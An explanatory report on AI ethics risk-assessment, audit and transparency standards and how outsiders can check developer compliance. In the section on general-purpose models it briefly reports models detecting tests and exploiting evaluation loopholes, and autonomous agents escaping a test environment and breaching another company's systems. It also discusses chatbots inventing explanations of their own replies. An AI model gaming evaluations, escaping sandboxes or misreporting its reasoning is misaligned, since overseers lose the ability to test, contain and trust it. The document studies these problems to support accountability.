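# Standards for ethical risk assessment, auditing and transparency of AI, and whether developers can be shown to follow them

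## What a standard asks and what an audit can show

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that set out what developers of AI systems must or should do. Some describe how to look for ethical hazards, which are possible sources of ethical harm, such as a chatbot that deceives its users or leaves them unhealthily dependent on it. Others require or recommend that developers disclose how they built a system or let an outsider audit it. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding.

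Much of the interest in these standards now concerns frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. It reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. A company can easily announce that it follows a policy or a standard, but showing that it does takes evidence and someone in a position to check it.

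### Requirements and guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instructs its drafters to use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in a German newsletter on workplace safety and standards, explain that a user of a standard may not depart from a requirement, whereas a recommendation favours one possibility among several. A developer can therefore skip half of a document written in "should" and still truthfully say that it used the document, and an auditor would have no requirement on which to fail it. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn, however, that a judge or a business partner may later decide that a company knew the non-binding text and had to observe it.

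Requirements also differ in how specific they are. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and allows it to be detailed or general. The invented examples "the developer shall consider effects on users" and "the developer shall measure error rates for these six groups before every release" both fit this definition. Almost any memo on the subject would satisfy the first, so an outsider learns very little from a developer's passing it.

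### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a standard. It can cover a product, a process, an organisation or a management system (the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control an activity). In a first-party assessment, the developer checks itself. In a second-party assessment, the assessor either has an interest in using the product, such as a customer, or represents users, such as a consumer regulator. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user.

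According to a note in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an outside consultant who works on an AI company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment, so a report from an outside firm may not be independent. The vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so an auditor whom the developer hires and pays can still count as a third party.

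When a third party finds that the requirements are met, it may issue a certificate, a written statement to that effect within a stated scope. Certification is only one possible result of a third-party audit, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO itself certifies nobody, as its page *Conformity assessment* explains, although people often call companies "ISO certified". Certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, so two certificates for the same standard can deserve quite different amounts of trust.

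Readers also need to check a certificate's scope. A certificate for the way a company runs its customer-service chatbot would not cover how the company trains its next model. After issuing a certificate, the certifier repeats its checks, a process termed surveillance in the vocabulary, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

### Audits and evaluations

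An audit is a systematic, independent process in which an auditor gathers evidence, judges it against stated criteria and reports the result. ISO/IEC note that these criteria must be fixed before the audit, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect.

AI developers mostly use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subject areas that yields a percentage score for how truthful a model is. The score may be useful evidence in an audit, but it does not show what percentage would be good enough, who ran the test, which version of the model was tested, or whether the developer held back worse results. Mökander and colleagues add that a high score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field, a limit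 of the test that honest reporting would not remove.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish audits from evaluations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use the word "audit" throughout *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, though the tasks in their experiments are evaluations. Their results still bear on what an auditor needs. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the tested model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. Extra queries and a larger network helped more than internal access in estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Access to one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the model's computation, was crucial for spotting lies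 by four large language models, and access to further layers added little.

Goyal and colleagues trained their own small classifiers for two of these three tasks, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to a commercial model. But it seems right that no single level of access suits every audit, and that a developer who refuses one kind of access can sometimes offer another.

### Following a process and being safe

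An auditor of a management system looks for evidence that an organisation follows its own procedures, for example that somebody assessed the risks before a release and that a person with the authority to stop the release signed the assessment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping such evidence in a chronological ledger, built so that tampering leaves traces, which links technical records (models, data, training runs, deployments) to approvals and waivers. An auditor can use the ledger to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised the change, but even a complete ledger doesn't show that the decision was a good one.

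Tests of the finished system have the opposite weakness, because they show how one version of a product behaves but not how its developer works. Mökander and colleagues cite a study which found that commercial software for guessing people's gender from photographs made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. After the findings were published, all the providers quickly improved their accuracy, which suggests that the cause was poor risk management rather than any intrinsic difficulty. The outside test found a problem that the companies' own processes had missed, but it could not show whether the companies would catch the next one.

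An audit of process supports claims about an organisation's habits, and a test supports claims about a system under the test's conditions, but calling the system "safe" claims more than either can support. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job that auditors do. They also propose graded levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit's conclusion justifies.

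### Three layers of audit for language models

Mökander and colleagues tried to combine these kinds of checks for large language models, which underlie systems such as ChatGPT. They propose outside audits at three levels.

A governance audit examines the developer. The auditor reviews whether the developer's management structures can catch risks specific to language models, documents how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what when something fails. Of the three audits, this one requires the deepest access, because the auditor needs to see staff, facilities and internal documents as well as training data. The full report goes to the developer's management and directors and usually stays private.

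A model audit examines the language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four characteristics: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile inputs, resistance to attempts to extract private training data, and truthfulness. The auditor needs direct access to the model and its training data, but does not need to see how the company runs itself.

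An application audit examines a product built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the model's developer intended, then looks at the product's effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. The auditor often needs only public information and the ability to query the product.

When a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, an application audit can reveal that the tool ranks some groups of applicants lower. But the firm may not know what was in the model's training data, and every other product built on the model could inherit the same flaw. A model audit might trace the flaw to the data, but it could not settle whether a given ranking is unjust discrimination, because that depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A governance audit can check whether the model's developer has a procedure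 for acting on complaints about the tool, but it cannot foresee every way people will use the model. Mökander and colleagues therefore want the results of each audit to inform the others. Application auditors would use the limitations identified in the model audit to decide what to look for, and the developer would receive records of harm from applications.

The argument for combining the layers is persuasive, but the evidence that the combination works is weaker. Mökander and colleagues base their proposal on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on a trial at a developer. They also leave open who should do the auditing. They want auditors to be independent but also to collaborate closely with the developer, and they concede that private firms that depend on good relations with their clients may collude with them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*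 (2026) says that current audits of language-model systems focus on model capabilities and on applications in particular domains, which would leave the developer's governance as the least examined layer.

### Why general-purpose models fit older standards badly

Technology auditors have traditionally started from a system's purpose. A system that reads medical scans, for example, has a definite job, so an auditor can ask how well it does that job and what happens when it fails. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. Its developer cannot list everything customers will build on it, so a requirement to assess the risks of "the intended use" is very hard to apply.

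Developers also keep changing the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of the assessment may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat the finding as expired once those conditions lapse. A certificate that a company renews on a fixed schedule is poorly suited to this approach, unless it covers only things that change slowly, such as the management system.

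An auditor can learn little about a language model's behaviour by reading its code. In older rule-based software, the source code showed the decision logic, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical values set during training. The auditor has to infer that behaviour from the training data, the design and a sample of outputs, and this inference has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Auditors therefore have to consider whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so in real use.

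Finally, companies use their models internally before release, and some models may never reach the public. Rules that apply only once a product enters the market don't cover this period, when models can already do harm. Goyal and colleagues, for example, describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the three layers above, governance audits are the best placed to catch such cases, because a model that stays inside the company may have no outside application to audit. Mökander and colleagues intended governance auditors to look at safeguards around high-risk projects that a developer would rather not discuss in public.

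### The main instruments

The documents in the table come from standards bodies, governments, universities and private companies. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that publishes technical standards. "In principle" means that a third party could certify compliance with the document's requirements, whether or not anyone offers such certification.

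| Instrument | Year | Kind | Certifiable? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | 2016, revised 2023 | British guidance on ethical hazards of robots | No | The developer |
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | Process standard for ethical concerns in design | In principle | The developer, or an assessor it hires |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Standard for transparency of autonomous systems | In principle | The developer, or an assessor it hires |
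| New York City Local Law 144 | 2021, in effect 2023 | City law on automated hiring tools | No | An independent auditor; the city enforces |
| AI Verify | 2022 | Singaporean testing framework and software toolkit | No | The developer, or a tester it hires |
| EU Digital Services Act | 2022 | EU law on online platforms | No | An audit firm the platform hires; the European Commission supervises |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on AI risk management | No | The developer |
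| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system | Yes | A certification body |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2023, later editions | Academic scoring of what developers disclose | No | University researchers |
| IEEE 7003 | 2024 | Standard on algorithmic bias | In principle | The developer, or an assessor it hires |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on AI impact assessment | No | The developer |
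| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act | No | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | State law on frontier developers | No | State authorities |
| AIUC-1 | 2025 | Private standard for AI agents | Yes | An outside auditor |
| White House accord | 2026 | Voluntary agreement with AI companies | No | An outside auditor |

Only ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 lead to a certificate as a matter of course, and in seven of the fifteen rows the developer can do all the checking itself. A row can't show how demanding an instrument is, though, or whether it suits a company that trains frontier models. For that, each case needs the same four questions:

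1. What does it require, and how much of that is binding?
2. Does it fit a frontier model, with no fixed use, frequent changes and a life inside the company before release?
3. What evidence would show that a developer had applied it?
4. Who can check that evidence, and with what access?

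## Ethical risk assessment: BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42005

An ethical risk assessment extends a method that safety engineers use for machines. Engineers list what could cause harm, judge how likely and serious each harm is, and decide how to reduce it. An ethical assessment considers physical hazards such as fires and falls, but also deception, addiction and loss of privacy. BS 8611 describes how to do this for robots, IEEE 7000 for engineered systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42005 for AI systems. The developer normally carries out the assessment, so outsiders depend on the developer's written record and on whether anyone else could test it.

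### BS 8611 and the hazards of robots

BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), is a British Standards Institution (BSI) guide for people who design and operate robots. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BSI replaced it with a revised edition in March 2023.

BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. It defines an ethical risk as the probability of such harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard.

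The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of trust and loss of employment. A trade-press article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces one row of the hazard table. The hazard is that a robot trusts a human inappropriately, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, with a comment that the robot should be able to reach a safe state. The last column gives software verification and expert guidance as the means of checking. Elsewhere the guide also lists user validation, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests.

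The row lists kinds of check but no pass mark. The closest thing to one is a general principle that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. The article also reports that validation may well produce different outcomes with different users, which makes a single pass mark hard to set.

A developer cannot truthfully claim to comply with BS 8611, because the foreword to the 2016 edition rules out such claims. The foreword also says the guide does not cover "non-embodied autonomous systems", which would include a chatbot. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), has an updated table for identifying ethical risks, but BSI still describes it as guidance on robots.

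### A robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and an internet connection. It recognises its owner, tells stories and lets parents watch, listen and speak through it remotely. Winfield and Winkle identify 13 hazards, rate each one high, medium or low, and propose mitigations.

One hazard is that the child may be deceived into believing that RoboTed has feelings for her. Winfield and Winkle rate this risk as medium and suggest designing the chatbot to avoid language that implies feelings, so that it never says it likes her or asks why she is sad. They also rate addiction as medium, and suggest exploring a function that makes the bear need sleep. They give a high rating to the risk that parents come to rely on RoboTed as a child minder, and propose removing that function. RoboTed is imaginary, but the example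 shows how an assessment can lead to a product that does less.

However, unlike BS 8611's own table, the published tables have no column for verifying the mitigations they list. Any designer could pass a test of whether they had "explored" a sleep function. The proposal to delete a child's recordings immediately after use is much easier to test, because an auditor could look for the recordings. Winfield and Winkle concede that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much.

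*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) also assesses a toy that people can buy. Purrble is a small plush animal with a fast "heartbeat" that slows when a child cuddles it, and its designers expect that a child who soothes it will calm down too. The listed hazards include dependency, where a child becomes more anxious when the toy is unavailable, and overreliance, where people use it as a quick fix and leave deeper problems alone. Deception is not listed, even though children project emotions onto a simple points counter. The RoboTed assessment listed a similar belief as a hazard. Perhaps the difference is justified, since Purrble never speaks and its apparent anxiety is part of how it helps. But it shows how much the results depend on the assessors' judgment, even when some of the same people do both assessments.

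A published list of hazards will also miss some. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that developers have no established method for finding ethical hazards and no legal duty to show that they have dealt with them. In a workshop, five participants examined an assistive robot using guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite". They discussed, for example, what would happen if the robot had less autonomy than its user expected. They found hazards missing from the usual lists, including the erosion of a user's confidence. Menon and Rainer acknowledge that the workshop was only a proof of concept, with five people and too little time to try every combination.

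### IEEE 7000 and the path from values to requirements

Whereas BS 8611 starts from what could go wrong, IEEE 7000 starts from what people value, including the good a system might do, and turns those values into engineering requirements. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the next year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the process. Its account is sympathetic, since Spiekermann was vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 project and Winkler belonged to its working group.

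The design team first studies the context of use. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analysed an app that tracks older customers inside a clothes shop. Students who had read a list of ethical principles picked privacy as the most important issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop. These customers cared most about getting help from staff and were willing to share their location in return.

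To elicit values, the team and a broad group of stakeholders then discuss three questions, each taken from a tradition in moral philosophy:

1. Which human, social or economic values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale (utilitarianism)?
2. What would it do to the character of those people in the long term (virtue ethics)?
3. Which principles that the team members want to preserve in society would it affect (duty ethics)?

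Across three case studies, each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 distinct ways the platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote.

The team groups these results around core values. Privacy might be a core value, with informed consent as one of its qualities. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the team adds missing ones from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. They also consider laws and existing ethical guidelines. In the clothes shop, data-protection law might lead them to move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high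 enough to keep the app legal.

Next, the team translates each quality into an "ethical value requirement". For informed consent, the requirement could be that users can consent easily, based on information they can access instantly and a layperson can understand. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software. For instance, a help button in the shop's app is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to respond to it.

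Finally, the team considers what might prevent the system from meeting each requirement (the threats) and designs features to counter them (the controls). For riskier systems it also estimates the likelihood and potential damage of each threat, and records the risk that remains. A document called the Value Register links every control by a numbered chain to the requirement, quality and core value behind it, so an engineer who later wants to delete a feature can look up why it is there.

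All this is demanding. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that tried the method, said it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Managers at the telemedicine company had settled the business purpose before the assessment and were reluctant to change it. Developers also need access to their key suppliers' systems, and a small firm that builds on another company's language model would probably struggle to get it.

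The UK's standards committee urges caution about IEEE 7000 in the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), because the standard "has not been widely used internationally". Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* (2022) notes that IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A language model developer could therefore complete every stage and still not know how to train a model that meets the requirements.

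### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. According to BSI's *Framework published to assess ethical and operational impact of AI* (2025), the standard helps its users assess foreseeable uses and analyse direct and indirect effects. An assessor would therefore consider the system's users as well as people who never use it and may not know it exists.

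The standard is also more specific about timing. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, an article by the law firm CMS, developers should assess a system when they design it, when they deploy it and whenever something significant changes, such as its users, its intended use or the law. They should also define thresholds for sensitive and prohibited uses, and decide in advance who must approve sensitive ones. One annex provides a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and another a template for the assessment. CMS describes many of these steps as requirements, although the standard is only guidance. It supports ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which also calls for impact assessment.

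### A chat assistant for lonely users

Suppose a company offers a general chat assistant for writing, programming and answering questions, and finds that some people talk to it at night about loneliness or grief. The company decides to assess this use by combining the three standards. The company and its numbers are invented.

The assessment begins with the context in which people use the assistant. Some of these users have friends and a therapist, and others have neither. Some are under 18, even if the terms of service prohibit it. The company interviews users, their relatives, clinicians and helpline staff. Following ISO/IEC 42005, it separates the possible effects on individuals, groups and society. An individual might become dependent on the assistant. Speakers of less common languages might get worse replies in an emergency. Society might change if many people took their troubles to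 a commercial product before they took them to each other. The assessors also record benefits, such as having something to talk to at three in the morning. They classify emotional support as a sensitive use, so a named executive has to approve each new version of the model.

The interviews yield four core values: comfort, honesty, independence and privacy. Users rank comfort first, while clinicians prefer honesty and independence. Spiekermann and Winkler report that in 2017, when told "I am so sad", an American Alexa device said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while a Russian Yandex device replied that nobody had said life was fun. The company's leaders and the stakeholder representatives put honesty first and comfort second, which counts against both replies.

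For honesty, the Value Register might contain the following chain. The quality is that the assistant does not lead users to believe it has feelings for them. The requirement is that it never claims to love, miss or need a user, even after hours of conversation. One threat is that the people who rate replies during training prefer affectionate ones. The control is a rating guide that marks such claims as errors, and training examples of replies that are warm but honest. The test is in the first row of the table.

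| Hazard | Risk | Mitigation | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A user believes the assistant loves her and acts on that belief | Train the assistant not to claim feelings for users | Run 500 long scripted conversations in which a lonely user asks for affection; outside raters read the replies | No reply claims love, longing or need |
| Dependency | A user becomes anxious when the assistant is unavailable | Suggest breaks; never plead with a user to stay | Give half of 2,000 adult volunteers access for eight weeks, withdraw it for three days, then measure everyone's anxiety | Average anxiety among users is at most 2 points higher than among non-users, on a 100-point scale |
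| Overreliance | A user in crisis talks only to the assistant and gets no other help | Recognise signs of crisis and name a local helpline | Run 400 conversations written by clinicians, half of which contain signs of crisis | The assistant names a working helpline in at least 198 of the 200 crisis conversations and at most 10 of the others |
| Over-trust | A user shares secrets in the belief that nobody else can read them | Show a short, plain notice before the first personal conversation | Ask 600 new users who can read their chats and how long the company keeps them | At least 90% answer both questions correctly in every age group |
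| Disturbed relationships | A user withdraws from friends and family | Encourage contact with other people; do not disparage them | In the eight-week trial, ask volunteers to log their time with others | Users spend at most 5% less time with others than non-users |

Every criterion is useful because the company could embarrass itself by failing it. But even if all 500 conversations in the deception test go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence (approximately three divided by the number of trials). With a million such conversations a month, that would allow up to about 6,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the scripts are a random sample of what lonely users write, which they aren't.

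### What carries over from robots

The company could take most of its hazards from the toy assessments. The Purrble assessment includes dependency, overreliance and disturbed relationships, and RoboTed's includes deception and over-trust. The company could also fairly easily adopt the practice of pairing each hazard with a mitigation and a check, and the advice to involve psychologists and a wide range of users.

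The boundaries of a general assistant are harder to define than those of Purrble, which has one purpose, no network connection and software that cannot change after manufacture. Winfield and colleagues say that if Purrble proved useful to people other than children, it would need an additional assessment. A general assistant constantly gains new kinds of users and uses, and under ISO/IEC 42005 such changes are grounds for reassessment. A company that took this literally would never finish reassessing. It could instead reassess before each new model and whenever emotional conversations exceed a set share of the total. That seems workable, but it covers only the uses that the company has thought to count.

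Removing a dangerous function is also harder in a language model. RoboTed's designers can delete the child minder, but emotional support isn't a separate component of a language model. An assistant trained to refuse any conversation about sadness would turn people away when they most needed a reply, and would probably frustrate a novelist writing a funeral scene. It would also be a poor listener if it followed RoboTed's rule against asking a child why she is sad.

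BS 8611's comparison with a human operator is also ambiguous for the chat assistant. A robot that lifts boxes is compared with a worker who lifts the same boxes, but the assistant could be compared with a therapist, a friend or nobody, and the choice may determine whether the product passes. A chat model, unlike a plush toy, may also behave better in a test than in real use.

### Scoring how developers gather training data

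Khan and Prithula (2025), in *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM*, apply ethical risk assessment to the collection of training data for language models, not to the models' behaviour. They say that few established methods measure these risks. They propose that a human auditor answer 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer acquired the data from its proper owner, whether the data identifies individuals and whether those people can later opt out. Each answer has a numerical value, and the values combine into four scores, for sourcing, potential harm, transparency and the rights of the people the data describes. The sum of these is the ethical risk score, with higher scores indicating greater risk.

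Khan and Prithula try this on two hypothetical developers. Alpha, a healthcare company, scores 1.4, and Beta, which advises university students, scores 8.4. But the paper's answers and equations give Beta only 5.4, because its harm score comes to 0, not the printed 3.

This is more than a slip in the arithmetic, because the formula itself has a flaw. For harm to people, it is:

harm = (data about people + data that identifies them) × breach of privacy wishes × (intended harm to those people + intended harm to others + accidental harm)

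A developer that says it respects people's privacy wishes gets a 0 for the middle term, which makes the whole product 0. Beta says it does, so its score is 0 even though it also answers "yes" when asked whether the data will be used to harm the people it describes. Alpha claims permission to use its data for model training, although the description of the company says it never explicitly obtained that permission.

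Khan and Prithula call their version a prototype and their weights illustrative, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished tool. They derive their questions from principles that they check against ten ethical theories, but the weights don't come from those theories. Kant's ethics, for example, gives no reason why missing permission to train a model should add 0.25 to a score. To their credit, Khan and Prithula printed every question, weight and equation, so any reader can find the mistake by hand.

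### Paperwork, and what an outsider could check

A sceptic could say that all these methods mainly produce paperwork. A company can fill in a template after it has decided to release a product, list a plausible mitigation for each hazard and change nothing. The published evidence does little to refute this. Spiekermann and Winkler report that their approach detects ten times more potential harms than ordinary development does, but this figure comes from research that Spiekermann co-wrote, and detecting more potential harms doesn't necessarily make a product safer.

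Requirements in an IEEE 7000 Value Register can include measurable thresholds, which testers and certifiers can later use. But in Spiekermann and Winkler's account, a team may also qualify a requirement with adjectives such as "easy". An auditor can do little with "comprehensible for laypeople" until someone adds a threshold, such as requiring 90% of new users to answer two questions correctly. The developer also chooses the threshold, so it can choose one that it already meets.

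In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's well-being, members of the public asked how they would know that such a robot was safe and called for extensive testing on a diverse range of people. An outsider could check some things about the chat assistant much more easily than others.

It is easiest to check whether a record exists. An outsider needs to see the Value Register and some proof of when the company wrote each entry, such as a tamper-evident log. This would expose an assessment that the company wrote after the release, but a complete record written on time could still describe tests that nobody ran.

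An outsider can check more easily for some hazards than for others whether the company ran its tests and got the results it reports. For deception and overreliance, an outsider can test the public product with new conversations, without the company's help. New conversations are better because the company may have trained its model on the old ones. For dependency and disturbed relationships, the outsider would need the trial's original plan and raw data, or the money to run another trial. To test a version that the company uses only internally, the outsider would need the company to grant access.

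No test can show that honesty should rank above comfort, or that it is acceptable for the assistant to omit the helpline for one in every hundred people in crisis. An outsider can still check who took part in the ranking, whether anyone's objections are missing from the record, and whether the thresholds agree with the stated priorities. If a company ranks independence highly but tolerates a large rise in anxiety when users lose access, people can see the contradiction without agreeing on moral philosophy. These checks require the company to share the assessment, and CMS says that under ISO/IEC 42005 developers report to outside parties only "where appropriate". IEEE 7001, a companion to IEEE 7000, deals directly with transparency. A company that follows only the three assessment standards could keep its entire register private, and outsiders could then examine only the public product.

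## Transparency: IEEE 7001 and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring the transparency of autonomous systems, meaning systems that can make decisions themselves in response to some input. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models. Both are relevant because a developer can carry out a careful risk assessment and then keep it private. Even a published statement can be false, or become false a few months later, so outsiders need different evidence to establish whether a developer disclosed something, whether it was true when published, and whether it is still true.

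### Transparency for five groups

IEEE published IEEE 7001 in March 2022 and lets anyone read it for free, according to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). The standard's scope includes chatbots, machine learning and training data sets. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses the draft to explain the thinking behind the standard.

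The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular person. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that means something to that person. A developer that handed a million lines of source code to the parents of a small child would therefore not have been transparent to them, although a safety engineer might be delighted. For this reason the standard has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups:

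- Users need to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The wider public, including bystanders, needs to know that it is dealing with a machine and what data the machine collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the developer tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and details of the training data.
- Incident investigators need a record of what happened before something went wrong.
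- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings and to see how the company manages itself. At level 2, they can see an ethical risk assessment of the system.

Aviation strongly influenced the investigators' scale. The IEEE Standards Association article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* contrasts the flight recorders on jets with the simpler recorders in some driverless cars, whose data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

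At every level, the assessor decides whether the required property is demonstrably present. The scales are independent, so a system can do well for certifiers and badly for users. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. For example, a toy could comply by announcing that it is a robot when someone switches it on. Winfield and colleagues say a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and that a company should report its level for each group along with the evidence.

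A company can use the scales to assess an existing system or to specify one it plans to build. Winfield and colleagues illustrate assessment with RoboTED, the imaginary teddy bear. They give it level 2 for investigators, assuming that its designers have added the data recorder that the earlier risk assessment recommended. To illustrate specification, they imagine a manufacturer that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals. The manufacturer decides that investigators need level 3, a log that includes the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 would add the reasons for those decisions, but the manufacturer writes down that this is unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording this explanation seems a good habit, since outsiders can challenge a stated reason much more easily than an unexplained omission.

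*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that used the published standard in this second way. Researchers designed a robot's explanations, gestures and surrounding signs to follow the standard's specifications for non-expert users and bystanders.

### Scoring a chat product

To illustrate the method, the scores below apply the scales for users and investigators to ChatGPT as OpenAI offered it in 2025, with its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores do not apply to today's ChatGPT.

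Much of the public evidence about a model comes from its model card or system card. In a model card, the developer describes how it trained and tested a model and what the model is for. A system card usually also covers the safeguards around the model. A card may contain little information. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 model cards which found that developers fill them in very unevenly.

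The levels for users follow a summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), and the levels for investigators follow the draft's version for robots.

| Group and level | What it requires | What the score rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1 | General information on how the system works and on its data | The system card names broad kinds of training data | Met, on a generous reading |
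| Users 2 | The same information in interactive form | Users can ask the chatbot about itself, but its answers may be wrong | Not shown |
| Users 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" | The chatbot answers, but the answer may not match the cause | Not shown |
| Users 4 | Answers to "what would you do if …?" | The chatbot answers, and outsiders can test the answers | Not shown without tests |
| Users 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Depends on explanations that pass level 3 | Not shown |
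| Investigators 1 | A recording that investigators can play back | OpenAI discloses a policy on keeping and deleting data, but a policy is not a recording | Not shown |
| Investigators 2 | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs | An investigator would have to see OpenAI's logs | Not shown |
| Investigators 3 | A log that follows a published standard and includes high-level decisions | As for level 2, plus a suitable standard | Not shown |
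| Investigators 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Presupposes a system whose reasons someone can recover | Not shown |
| Investigators 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Presupposes level 4 | Not shown |

So ChatGPT gets 1 for users and 0 for investigators. A score based on public documents is a minimum. OpenAI very likely has timestamped transcripts, since it runs a chat service, and showing them to an investigator might raise the second score to 2.

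User level 3 is the hardest to judge because a chatbot can appear to meet it without giving the honest information about causes that the definition of transparency requires. Any chatbot will give a fluent answer when a user asks "why did you say that?", but a language model produces that answer in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the earlier reply. Winikoff and colleagues argue that a system that invents its explanations could mislead people and be worse than one that offers none. Winfield and colleagues add that even properly designed explanations can make people trust a system too much.

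Winikoff and colleagues suggest two ways to make explanations reliable. A developer can generate them from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what that part did. If the explanations have to come from a separate model, the developer can test them by changing the supposed reason and checking whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a chat assistant fails to give a distressed user a helpline number and says this was because she had not mentioned any danger. An investigator could replay the conversation with a mention of danger added. If the assistant still omits the number, its explanation was wrong. Level 4 is easier to check because a tester can create the situation in the "what if" question and compare the prediction with what happens.

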